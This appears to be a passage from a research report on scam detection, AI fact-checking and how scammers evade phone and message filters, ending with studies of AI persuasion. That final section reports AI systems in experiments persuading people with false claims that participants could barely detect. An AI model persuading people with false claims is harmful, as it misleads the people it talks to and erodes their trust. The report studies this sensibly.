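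Chatbots are particularly weak at checking breaking news, since there may be little reliable evidence for them to find. Glauser cites a case in which Grok wrongly said that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Many people want news checked at this early stage, before human checkers have published anything.

### How long a correction lasts

All these experiments measured belief or trust soon after the check. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) also tested people ten days later, without help. Althea is an AI fact-checking tool they built. One group received its verdict with the supporting evidence, another used a version that led them through the evidence in steps, and a control group read unrelated news. The researchers later added a group who checked claims themselves with whatever websites or tools they liked, bringing the total to 961 people.

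| Group | Correct right after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance through the evidence | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

Most of the benefit disappeared within ten days. Among people who took both tests, those who had received a verdict scored 27 points higher than the control group on the same claims in the first test, but only about eight points higher in the second. A correction that fades this fast may still stop someone forwarding a rumour that evening, but it is much less useful when the belief affects later decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

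Neither version of the tool taught people to check new claims. This is especially disappointing for the guided version, because some users want to be taught. Peng, Lee and Lim held design workshops with 17 older Americans for *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*. The participants wanted chatbots to help them reach their own conclusions. Like the Taiwanese families who use Cofacts, they saw misinformation largely as a problem between people, and they hoped a chatbot could help settle arguments.

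The people who searched for themselves did best on new claims, but this is the least certain result in the table. The researchers recruited them separately, and only 46% returned for the later test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who came back may have been unusually keen or skilled. They may also have looked up the new claims, as they had the earlier ones. Churina and colleagues still found an advantage after a pessimistic adjustment for dropouts, but only a trial that randomly assigns everyone from the start could confirm it.

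Regular use of AI might even make people worse at judging news on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, had 67 people discuss real and fake news items with a chatbot over a month. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. In the Althea experiment, by contrast, people who had used the AI did about as well on new claims as those who had only read the news. One session with a chatbot may be too little to do harm, or the decline in the smaller study may have had another cause, such as boredom with the task.

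## How scammers and rumour-spreaders adapt

Every detector depends on a signal, such as a foreign number or a website address already on a blocklist. Once a detector costs scammers money, they have a reason to change the signal. Rumours also change as people pass them on, though often nobody intends to fool a checker.

| What changes | Signal that stops working | Counter-move |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A foreign, reported or listed number or website | Warnings about hidden numbers and unfamiliar links, and raids on relay equipment |
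| Channel | Calls and texts that a phone company can examine | Checks on the phone itself, which can read encrypted messages |
| Visibility | The page a scanner sees, or the traffic on the phone company's network | Checks in the visitor's own browser, and searches for illegal transmitters |
| Content | Links, requests for money and familiar wording | Software that follows the whole conversation |
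| The victim's behaviour | The victim's reaction to a warning | Protections around risky actions, such as forwarding calls |

### From foreign numbers to local ones

Taiwan is the clearest example of scammers responding to one defence after another. In 2023 the authorities began restricting calls from abroad that displayed Taiwan's own country code. By September, customers were receiving 17.7 million fewer international calls a month than in July (Shan, 2023, *NCC's scam call crackdown not over*). In 2024 phone companies added a spoken alert that plays before a customer answers a call from abroad.

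Scammers abroad then began routing their calls through relay equipment in Taiwan that holds local SIM cards, much like the SIM boxes that undermine call signing in the United States. The recipient sees an ordinary Taiwanese number and hears no alert. Police told TVBS News that the purpose was to avoid the alerts, which is better evidence that scammers were responding to them than timing alone. In one operation, police seized 14 relay devices and 929 SIM cards. With about 66 cards per device, a scammer can abandon a number as soon as people report it.

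Police seized many of these purpose-built devices, and the groups switched to ordinary Android phones, according to *轉接境外詐騙電話的 Android 手機與來電號碼* (2026). The groups recruit people to keep the equipment at home by offering part-time work or loans, or by posing as prosecutors who need help with a case. The recruits often insert SIM cards registered in their own names. A blocklist that flags such a number correctly identifies a scam call, but it also marks the number of someone who may not have understood the job. In November 2026 police announced a sweep that covered 38 sites and 48 people, according to 三立新聞網's *不玩傳統機房了！境外詐團「這1招」秒打進國內 掃蕩38據點、48人* (2026).

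Another group hid its numbers altogether, so an app like Whoscall had nothing to look up. *刑事局瓦解話務轉接鏈 工程師主謀等4人羈押禁見* (宋, 2026) reports that the group rented homes across Taiwan, installed landlines and used them to relay calls from abroad in which scammers posed as officials. Police arrested 16 people between July 2025 and April 2026.

On 2 March 2026 Chunghwa Telecom began testing a spoken alert for hidden-number calls. *NCC, telecoms working on anti-fraud alert* (Younger, 2026) reports that fraud cases had fallen since the test began. But the report was published little more than three weeks into the test, while police were still dismantling the landline group, so the alert may not have caused the drop.

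People can protect themselves, however the scammer disguises the number, by hanging up and calling the organisation on a number from its website or a bank card. Calling back the number on the screen is less safe, because the relay equipment works in both directions and may connect the call to the scammer.

Scammers also rotate their websites. Lu and Butler extracted 31,288 links from scams that people had posted on Reddit, and the 15 most common domains accounted for only 21% of them. They then looked up the links on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 security products. Nobody had ever submitted 71% of the links for analysis, or 90% of those from 2025. Some of the newest links may have had less time to be submitted, and a browser's blocklist may include sites that VirusTotal has never examined. Even so, a defence that blocks links only after somebody reports them will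 miss many.

Google's optional Enhanced protection for messages relies less on such reports. According to Pogorelec, it shows a fuller warning before the user opens a link from anyone outside their contacts. Scammers cannot avoid that warning by using a new web address, but many harmless links will also trigger it.

### Moving to another channel

Scams in Taiwan have become less concentrated on the phone. Whoscall counted 37% fewer scam calls and texts there in 2025, the steepest fall in Asia, according to Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026). In GASA's surveys, the share of people who encountered scams by phone call fell from 50% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, while the share who encountered them by email rose from 37% to 44%. The shares for social media and messaging apps also rose.

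Displacement would produce this pattern, but respondents could name more than one channel. Some scammers may have added email without giving up the phone, or different scammers may have become more active. Calls remain common in the region. In a GSMA survey (2025), victims in South-East Asia most often named messaging apps, voice calls and social platforms.

A single scam can also use several channels. GASA describes a scheme in which a social media post offers cheap concert tickets, a link leads to a request for a delivery fee, and someone posing as a bank employee then asks the victim for a payment code. A detector that examines only one of these stages may find little wrong.

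In the Philippines, scam texts declined through the first three quarters of 2025 and then rebounded. GMA Network reports these counts from Whoscall:

| | July–September 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 62,390 | 28,294 |
| Scam texts | 37,609 | 71,751 |
| Total | 99,999 | 100,045 |

The rise in scam texts almost exactly matches the fall in scam calls. This could be a coincidence, since the counts depend on who uses Whoscall and what they report. There is also no obvious new defence against calls that would have driven scammers away. They may have moved to texts because texting had become easier.

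A phone can check messages that the phone company cannot read. A feature on Google's Pixel phones flags suspicious messages in notifications from supported chat apps, before the user opens the app. Google is working with other manufacturers to bring it to more Android devices, according to Pogorelec.

### Hiding from scanners and phone companies

A scam page can show harmless content to an automated scanner and the real scam to a person. Lu and Butler point out that websites often treat requests from antivirus services differently from ordinary visits. They did not measure how many sites do this, and no public figures seem to show when the practice spread. Still, scammers have little reason to hide pages from scanners unless scanners are a threat. Chrome's on-device model avoids the problem by examining the page the visitor has open.

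Texts from fake base stations never pass through the phone company's filter, and a register of sender names cannot stop them. Whoscall attributed the late-2025 rebound in Philippine scam texts to these stations. In November 2026 Japanese authorities filed a criminal complaint against a 31-year-old suspected of operating one from a car in central Tokyo, according to 日本時事新聞's *偽基地局で携帯の通信を妨害した疑い、31歳を告発 関東総合通信局が警視庁と取締り* (2026).

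The Philippine case is consistent with scammers responding to filtering, because the number of texts had been falling before the equipment appeared. But fake base stations are seriously limited compared with bulk-texting accounts, which can reach a whole country from abroad. A fake base station reaches only phones within range, and someone has to bring it there, where radio inspectors and police can look for it.

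Other scammers send texts over the internet. Lu and Butler cite research that linked fake delivery notices to hijacked Apple accounts, which scammers used to send iMessages instead of ordinary texts. The two look much alike to the recipient, but Apple encrypts iMessages, so the phone company's filter can't scan them.

### Messages that give a detector little to examine

Some scams open with a greeting that asks only for a reply, with no link to look up and no request for money. In Lu and Butler's collection, reports of scams that depend on a reply roughly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, while reports of scams that depend on a link grew by 57% a year.

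An increase in scam reports on Reddit could explain why both kinds grew, but it less easily explains why one grew faster. However, two of the four forums that supplied the data are devoted to "scambaiting", in which people play along with scammers to waste their time. Scambaiting only works with scams that involve a conversation, so if those forums became more popular, reply scams would appear to grow faster than they did.

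Scammers can also vary the wording of a message so that filters don't recognise it. In Thailand they have used emojis, unusual characters and a mixture of languages to get past phone companies' filters, according to VietnamPlus' *Thailand faces rising wave of scam calls, messages*. This is among the better evidence that scammers evade filters deliberately, since odd characters do little to make a fake bank message more convincing. Filters can fairly easily convert lookalike characters to ordinary ones before checking the text.

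Messages reworded by a language model are harder to catch, because every copy can be fluent and different. Nobody knows how often scammers do this. Lu and Butler observed a sharp rise in reply scams between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT became available, but they could not tell AI-written messages from human ones. Many scammers have not varied their wording at all. Fake delivery notices remained nearly identical across senders, and the language models Lu and Butler tested recognised them well. If few phones run such a model, scammers lose little by reusing a script.

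Reading the whole conversation helps with both problems, as Adnan and colleagues found in their tests. But a harmless opening looks suspicious only once the scammer asks for something.

### Persuading victims to bypass protections

A scammer who has gained someone's trust can ask them to ignore a warning, share their screen or forward their calls. The detector may have correctly flagged the scam, but the victim believes the scammer over the warning.

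Android's newer protections for screen sharing and call forwarding therefore target those actions directly. Pogorelec reports that Android will also stop apps from turning on call forwarding in the background. This block doesn't depend on what the victim believes, but a determined victim can still dismiss the warning that appears when they enter a forwarding code.

These measures suggest that Google considers coaching a real problem, but Google has not published how common coaching is or whether it increased after scam warnings appeared. It would be useful to know what share of victims saw a warning before they paid, and what the scammer had told them about it. Banks and police could ask about both when they take a report.

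### How rumours changed on LINE in 2020

Rumours faced a different kind of defence, a database of earlier fact-checks. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19*, obtained 210,221 messages that people had forwarded to a Taiwanese fact-checking bot on LINE between January and July 2020. They analysed the 114,124 messages with at least 20 words, because their method worked poorly on short texts.

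To find versions of the same rumour, they measured how far apart two messages were:

distance = 1 − (distinct words in common / distinct words in the longer message)

One study used a distance of 0.6 as the cutoff for grouping messages. Replacing five words in a rumour of 60 distinct words produces a distance of about 0.08, so the two versions stay together. But if somebody joins the rumour to another one with 100 different words, the distance between the original and the combined message is about 0.63, and a checker using this cutoff would not match them.

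About 93% of the messages were grouped with at least one other message. The team then followed three large COVID-19 rumours in detail.

The first warned people not to go outside and quoted Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor famous for his work during the SARS epidemic. It originally told people to wait until the Lantern Festival in February, but later versions changed this to March and then to the Dragon Boat Festival in June. Some gave Zhong's age as 78 and others as 84. From 1 April, every copy attributed the warning to Chen Shih-chung, Taiwan's health minister.

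The second rumour claimed that salt water killed the virus. The Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked one version on 19 March. On 27 March that version merged with another salt-water rumour, and the combined message spread widely three days later. By April people were forwarding translations into English, Indonesian, Filipino and Tibetan.

The third listed precautions for a supposed "critical period" of the epidemic. On 12 February somebody cut the list from 18 items to 14, softened the language and added greetings from a medical association. Five days later, this version made up 333 of the day's 394 submissions. On 18 March, when Chen answered questions in the legislature, copies began to cite that appearance as the source.

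When only a date or name in a rumour changes, the bot can still find the old fact-check because most of the text is the same, but that check may not settle the new claim. For example, evidence that Zhong never gave a warning doesn't establish whether Chen did. A merged rumour may need two checks, and a translated one is hard to match because it shares almost no words with the original.

Wang and colleagues' data cannot really support their conclusion that fact-checks did not effectively reduce the spread of these rumours. They base this on the rumours returning repeatedly after the checks, but the data count how often people sent a rumour to a checker, which depends on doubt as well as spread. Submissions of the first rumour peaked at 205 on 2 April, the day the health ministry declared it false, and the announcement itself may have prompted people to check. The rumours might also have spread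 further without the checks.

The study did not test whether anyone made these changes to evade the checkers, but its dates provide a little evidence. Chen's name replaced Zhong's the day before the ministry's announcement, and the softened list appeared three days before the Taiwan FactCheck Center published its check, so neither change can have been a response to those corrections. The salt-water merger and the reference to Chen's appearance in the legislature both came after a check, so they could have been attempts at evasion.

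Ordinary retelling can explain most of what happened. People update dates that have passed, and some added a line saying they could not vouch for the message, which a deceiver would have little reason to do. False attributions are harder to excuse, because somebody had to invent them or make a careless mistake. But that person may have been trying to persuade relatives to stay at home, without thinking about a fact-checking database. A rumour can also become more persuasive without anyone planning it, if people make many small changes and forward only the most convincing versions.

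Stronger evidence of evasion would be a burst of new versions soon after each check, with changes concentrated in the words the bot uses for matching. Researchers could look for that pattern in the bot's records, but they could not trace who wrote the first altered copy because LINE's private chats are encrypted.

Checkers can respond the same way whatever the motive. The team's software grouped 10,000 messages in about 2.5 seconds, and its groups almost perfectly matched those from a slower method. A volunteer could answer a whole group at once and add a note when a new name or date appeared. This would have helped with the many versions of LINE's announcement about Notes.

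### Whether displacement cancels the gain

If scammers move to another channel, a defence can reduce scams on its own channel without protecting anyone. The displaced share is the rise in scams on other channels that the defence caused, divided by the fall on the channel it protects. At 100%, the total number of scams stays the same, and victims could even be worse off if the new channel allows larger thefts.

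In February 2025, Thai authorities cut off electricity and internet access to border areas where scam groups operated. Scam activity fell 32% but recovered by June as the groups moved their equipment and found other connections, according to Thai Newsroom's *thais hit by scam calls and sms 173 million times in 2025* (2026). The cutoff still spared the people whom scammers would have reached during those months, unless the groups later increased their activity to compensate.

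Taiwan's recent figures are more encouraging. In August 2026 police recorded 10,652 fraud cases, 22.3% fewer than a year earlier. Phishing-link cases about doubled, to 505, and losses from them rose 318%, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙新招暴增300%！張懷秋現身刑事局 驚曝「差點中招」店員1句話救他* (2026). That is an increase of about 250 cases, while other fraud fell by about 3,300. Even if every additional phishing case came from scammers who had abandoned another method, the increase offset less than a tenth of the fall. The average loss was also smaller, at about NT$108,000 per phishing case compared with roughly NT$400,000 for other cases.

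These are only recorded cases, and they would not include scammers who had switched to victims in other countries. They also compare just one month with the same month a year earlier, so they cannot show which defence, if any, caused the fall.

Displacement can help even when scammers keep operating, because the alternatives may be more expensive and riskier. To call Taiwan from abroad with a local number, a group now needs SIM cards, equipment and people in Taiwan whom police can arrest. Police estimated that closing the 11 relay stations in the earlier operation could prevent more than 50,000 calls a month, about 0.3% of the 17.7 million monthly international calls that disappeared in 2023. Police have surely not found every relay, and many of the lost calls may not have been scams, but it would take far more relays to replace that many calls.

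Scammers have also changed how they take payment. As Taiwan's authorities disrupted fraudulent bank accounts, some scammers began collecting cash in person. In GASA's survey, this method made up 20% of scam payments in Taiwan, compared with 12% across Asia. Collecting cash takes longer than a bank transfer and exposes the courier to arrest, but it also means the victim meets a criminal face to face, a harm that loss figures leave out.

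Researchers cannot tell from a single channel's counts whether a defence has protected people or only moved the scams elsewhere. They need the number of victims and total losses across every channel, for people with the defence and similar people without it. They should also track how much scammers pay for a working number or website, how long each one lasts and how many people scammers must contact to find one victim. If scams take more money and effort to run while total losses fall, the defence is probably hurting the scammers' business. If losses fall on the protected channel but not in total, the scammers have probably moved to other channels.

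Taiwan had a good opportunity to measure this when Chunghwa began testing its hidden-number alert before the other companies' full launch. Police could compare total fraud losses among Chunghwa's customers with those among other companies' customers, and see how the gap during that period differed from the gap before it. If scammers had started targeting the other companies' customers instead, the comparison would exaggerate the alert's benefit. A rise in those customers' losses after 2 March would be some evidence of such a shift.

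## Whether losses to scams have fallen

Recorded losses to scams have fallen fast in South Korea and Taiwan, and more slowly in Singapore. In Australia they rose in 2025 and dropped in early 2026, and in India they barely changed in 2025. The declines suggest that defences did more than push scammers from one channel to another, since that alone would leave total losses about the same.

| Country | 2025 (change from 2024) | 2026 so far (change from a year earlier) | What the figures count |
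|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 198,000 cases; no loss total in the same source | June: over 11,000 cases and NT$4.7 billion lost, both down | Fraud cases reported to police; the monthly figures cover phone and internet fraud |
| Singapore | 37,308 cases (−27.6%), S$913.1 million (−17.9%) | January–June: 16,821 cases (−14.4%), S$410.6 million (−17.9%) | Scams reported to police |
| Australia | 481,523 reports (−2.7%), A$2.18 billion (+7.8%) | January–March: 45,816 reports (−17.8%), A$76.7 million (−17%) | 2025: reports to five organisations, minus known duplicates; 2026: reports to the government's Scamwatch service only |
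| South Korea | 23,360 cases, 1.26 trillion won (+47%) | January–September: cases −50.2%, losses −57.5% | Voice phishing recorded by police |
| India | Over 2.4 million complaints, 225 billion rupees (−1.5%) | – | Complaints to the home ministry's cybercrime portal and fraud-reporting system |

The counting rules differ too much for a comparison between countries. Changes within one country are more informative, provided its rules stayed the same.

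### South Korea

South Koreans lost a record 1.26 trillion won (about US$900 million) to voice phishing in 2025 (최, 2026, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야"*). Phone defences should matter more for this crime than for most, because 94% of the cases between January and August 2026 began with a call or a text. Monthly losses have since fallen from 109 billion won to 25.7 billion, the lowest in about three years (김, 2026, *1090억→257억…지독했던 보이스피싱 확 꺾였다*). The January–September figures in the table come from *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (이, 2026).

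The timing suggests that phone detectors did not start the fall in cases. LG Uplus and KT were both offering detectors by January 2025, yet cases kept rising until September. In October, they were 32.8% lower than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026).

Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026) reports two larger phone measures that came after that. In November, the police and phone companies began suspending scammers' numbers within ten minutes instead of two or three days. In December, AI call warnings became a basic function of Samsung phones and of the three operators' phone apps.

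Police action abroad fits the timing better. The police set up a joint response team in September 2025 and brought a group of suspects back from Cambodia in early October (Financial News, *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October*, 2025). A five-month crackdown caught 26,130 suspects (Financial News, *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months*, 2026). China's fraud cases have also fallen since October 2025 (Yang, *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, 2026). South Korea's call warnings cannot explain the fall in China, but raids on scam compounds in South-East Asia, where gangs target people in both countries, could explain part of both falls.

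The phone measures may still have added to the fall, since by July 2026 cases were 61.7% lower than a year earlier. But banks were also doing more, and a new platform that lets banks, phone companies and police share information stopped 66 billion won of transfers between October 2025 and July 2026. Losses in those ten months were 481 billion won lower than in the same months a year earlier, so the platform accounts for at most about a seventh of the drop, unless it also deterred scammers.

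South Korea reports losses from investment chat room scams, romance scams and fake bookings separately from voice phishing. Scammers could have switched from voice phishing to these, but losses from them were also falling by mid-2026, according to Financial News' *Damage from 'new types of scams' such as no-show fraud* (2026).

### Taiwan

Taiwan's parliament passed four anti-fraud laws in July 2024, and the cabinet opened a command centre the next month. Since then monthly cases have fallen 43% and losses 71%, according to *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯, 2026).

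Much of the improvement came from a fall in losses to fake investments, from between NT$200 million and NT$300 million a day to about NT$30 million. The government credits the removal of fake investment advertisements, questions from bank staff when customers make large transfers, and faster alerts about suspicious accounts. It is plausible that removing advertisements helped, because Taiwan's police found that 97.9% of investment-scam victims in July 2024 had first encountered the scam through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Caller identification could have done little to prevent those cases. The warning pages for scam websites began only in August 2026, too late to have contributed.

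Losses to scams involving fake online shops and social media posts rose 733%, but they still make up only about 9% of the total. That increase offset roughly 3% of the fall in other losses.

The two-year comparison starts from a single month, after unusually high losses had led the government to act. Comparisons with the previous year show smaller falls. In April 2026, cases were down 13% and losses 36%, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026). For January to October, Taichung's police reported 20.7% fewer cases and 44.1% lower losses in their city, but warned that fake investment scams had recently begun to increase again.

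Longer comparisons are unreliable because police seem to have changed what they record. In New Taipei, recorded fraud rose from 4,369 cases in 2022 to 22,007 in 2024 and 37,965 in 2025, according to 新北市政府警察局's *114年新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2026). The same police force had reported solving more than 99% of cases each year from 2019 to 2022, which is hard to believe for a crime often run from abroad. The older counts probably left out many unsolved cases. Even the 198,000 cases in the national dataset, *Overview of the police's handling of fraud cases in 114* (2026), may therefore be a poor baseline for earlier years. (The 114 is 2025 in Taiwan's calendar.)

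### Singapore

Singapore's main call and text filters and its compulsory register of sender names started between October 2022 and January 2023. Text scams fell, but the total number of scams recorded by police rose from 13,576 in the first half of 2022 to 22,853 in the first half of 2023 and 26,563 in the first half of 2024.

The total has fallen since. According to the Singapore Police Force, scams that began with a phone call dropped from 3,206 to 1,631 in the first half of 2026, accounting for more than half of the overall decline. Scams on messaging platforms fell only 2.0%, and those on shopping platforms rose 1.8%. The full-year figures in the table come from the police force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

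Several measures could have reduced the phone scams. In February 2026 Singapore limited each subscriber to ten SIM cards on monthly contracts. Police cut off 47,500 phone lines in six months, and the major banks' apps began notifying customers when a call really came from the bank. Courts have been able to sentence scammers to caning since 30 December 2025. These changes came so close together that national totals don't show the effect of each one.

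The reported 17.9% fall in losses for early 2026 is probably too large, because it compares a first estimate with a figure that the police have had a year to revise. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million and later raised them to S$500.2 million. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a fall of 10%. The police raised their figure for the first half of 2024 even more, from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). Case counts are steadier. The count for early 2025 was 19,665 in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) and was later revised to 19,644.

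A few very large losses can also change a trend. The median loss in the first half of 2026 was S$1,350, but the average was about S$24,400. Losses from scammers who impersonate people on social media rose 71.3%, to S$3.9 million. One victim lost S$2.1 million of that, and without that case losses would have fallen. In only 262 cases, scams that trick companies into paying false invoices and similar requests cost S$57.3 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. A call detector on a customer's phone would not have prevented most of those cases.

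### Australia

Reports of text scams to Australia's Scamwatch fell 62.4% in 2025, but losses rose from A$14.0 million to A$17.9 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The Centre attributes the rise to several large losses. Filters may stop most of the cheap, identical messages that many people report and few fall for, but miss the rarer ones that lead to large thefts.

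Losses to phone scams reported to Scamwatch fell by A$34.7 million. But losses to scams that began online rose by A$28.4 million, and total losses also rose. Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* warns that scammers are moving to online channels that a new national framework will not cover.

The national total combines reports to Scamwatch, police, banks, a victim-support charity and the financial regulator, so changes in how people report can look like changes in crime. The regulator's figure rose by A$41.6 million, about a quarter of the national increase. The Centre says a simpler online form and a single case with many overseas victims may explain this rise. The banks' data service also stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2025 figure covers more banks than the previous one.

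The starting date also matters here. Phone companies had to start blocking scam calls in 2020 and scam texts in 2022. Losses rose from A$1.8 billion in 2021 to A$3.1 billion in 2022, then fell to A$2.0 billion by 2024. Losses therefore rose after the call rules and fell after the text rules, but neither change is strong evidence of the rules' effect. The early 2026 figures, from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*, cover only three months and predate the compulsory register of sender names.

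### India

Indians reported losing 225 billion rupees (about US$2.6 billion) to cyber fraud in 2025, more than three quarters of it to investment scams, according to ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025*. The Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* puts the number of complaints that year at more than 2.4 million. Reported losses had tripled in 2024, from 75 billion to 228 billion rupees, according to The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025). Part of that increase may reflect wider use of the reporting system, which dates only from 2021.

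The national figures are hard to reconcile with Airtel's claim that losses on its network were 68.7% lower in June 2025 than in September 2024, when it launched its spam warnings. Airtel has roughly a third of India's mobile customers. If they also accounted for a third of losses, and their losses had been that much lower throughout 2025, other customers' losses would have had to rise by about a third to leave the national total almost unchanged. Scammers could have shifted to other companies' customers on that scale, but more likely the two months Airtel chose were untypical.

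Banks were also tightening their controls. By early 2026 they had used a government register of suspects to decline transactions worth 95 billion rupees, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026).

### Losses that nobody reports

Official totals leave out victims who tell nobody. A national survey in Australia found that 2.7% of people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, and that 71% of them notified an authority or heard from one.

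Estimates that try to include unreported losses are very large. GASA put losses across 13 Asian markets at US$136.5 billion in a year, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses of up to US$114.1 billion for Asia and the Pacific in 2025, according to 中央社's *聯合國：亞太地區2025年詐騙損失最高估達3.7兆元* (2026). Survey-based totals are too uncertain to track yearly changes, because a few respondents with large losses can change the total substantially.

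Under-reporting distorts a trend only if the share of victims who report changes. If 30% of victims reported one year and 40% the next, recorded cases would rise by a third with no change in crime. Anti-scam campaigns usually encourage reporting, so a recorded fall during a campaign is more believable than a recorded rise. Counts of scam advertisements depend even more on the effort put into finding them. 三立新聞網's *詐騙通報激增2萬件！金管會：與台股熱絡有關* (2026) reports that Taiwan's financial regulator attributed a rise in 2026 partly to AI software that searches for these advertisements and partly to a booming stock market, which attracts scammers.

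### Comparing people with and without a defence

A South Korean education scheme shows how easily one measure can get credit for a national trend. Toss Bank and the police trained 3,426 people at 70 institutions over five months. Voice phishing in the areas involved was 52.9% lower in June to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to 지 (2026), in *“보이스피싱 52.9% 증발”...토스뱅크·경찰청 합작 ‘동네 베테랑’의 위력*. But cases nationwide fell 50.2% from January to September, and 61.7% in July alone, so the areas with the scheme may have done no better than the rest.

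In a more direct test of one defence, Singapore's police gave selected banks the details of accounts linked to scams. For each account, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. This shows that sharing data helps banks find scam accounts, but the police did not report how much money it saved.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of detectors that run on the phone. Google and the South Korean operators have cited surveys, accuracy figures and loss estimates in support of theirs. South Korea could get better evidence from existing records. For most of 2025, LG Uplus and KT customers had access to a call detector and SK Telecom customers did not. Police could look up each victim's operator and check whether losses grew more slowly among LG Uplus and KT customers. A large data breach at SK Telecom in April 2025 would complicate the comparison, because many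 customers changed operator and scammers may have exploited the news.

### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial would avoid such problems. Google's call detector is a good candidate because it is off by default. Google could turn it on for randomly chosen phones and leave the others as they are for a year. It would tell the owners of the chosen phones and let them turn the detector off. An independent body could then match the phone numbers against police and bank records and give Google only the totals for each group.

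The main outcome should be whether a person lost money to a scam that began with a call. The amount lost is a worse measure, because one or two huge thefts could decide the result. Researchers would need bank records and a survey as well as police reports, because a warning might make victims more likely to go to the police.

South Korea's 23,360 cases in 2025 amount to about one for every 2,200 people. Singapore's phone scams, at the rate of early 2026, come to about one for every 1,900. Suppose that one person in 2,000 would lose money to a phone scam during the year, and that the detector prevents a fifth of those losses. With p for the yearly risk and r for the share of losses prevented, the number needed is roughly:

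people per group = 7.85 × (2 − r) / (p × r²)

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With p = 0.0005 and r = 0.2:

7.85 × 1.8 / (0.0005 × 0.04) ≈ 706,000

The trial would need about 1.4 million phones, with roughly 353 victims expected in the group without the detector and 283 in the group with it. It would need ten times as many people as the example in the first section because the risk is a tenth as high.

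A trial that only invited people to turn the detector on would have to be much larger. If 30% accepted and the detector prevented a fifth of their losses, losses across the invited group would fall by only 6%, and the trial would need about 8.5 million people per group. A trial could be smaller if it recruited recent victims and turned the detector on for one group of them. If one in 50 would otherwise lose money to another phone scam within a year, about 18,000 people per group would be enough, though the result might not apply to other people.

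Even the large trial could not rule out displacement. In early 2026, 9.7% of Singapore's scams began with a call, so preventing a fifth of those would reduce all scams by only about 2%. Detecting a reduction that small would take around seven million people per group, more than Singapore's whole population of about six million.

Simulated scams offer a cheaper first step. From March to August 2026, Singapore ran an exercise with about 5,000 participants, in which automated callers imitated scammers who pose as officials. If organisers gave half the participants a call detector, and it reduced the share who complied from 20% to 15%, about 900 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Participants who know a test call is coming are more alert than usual, so the results would be a poor guide to real losses. They would still show whether people heed the warning.

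Google or Samsung could run the larger trial during an ordinary staged release, in which some phones get a feature before others. They should also ask a sample of users in both groups whether they cut short any genuine calls from banks or clinics. Following everyone for a second year would help show whether the benefit fades as scammers adapt, but the comparison group would have to wait another year for the detector.

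## How far the evidence applies to AI persuasion

A person who loses money to a scam usually finds out, and the bank has a record of the payment, but someone whose opinion changes after a conversation with an AI system may never notice. The change may also be harmless. Some scam-detection methods might still help people who don't want a chatbot to steer them, but how much depends on how AI persuasion works and how often people encounter it.

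### How strongly AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised support by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

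Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

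In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger. Among those surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

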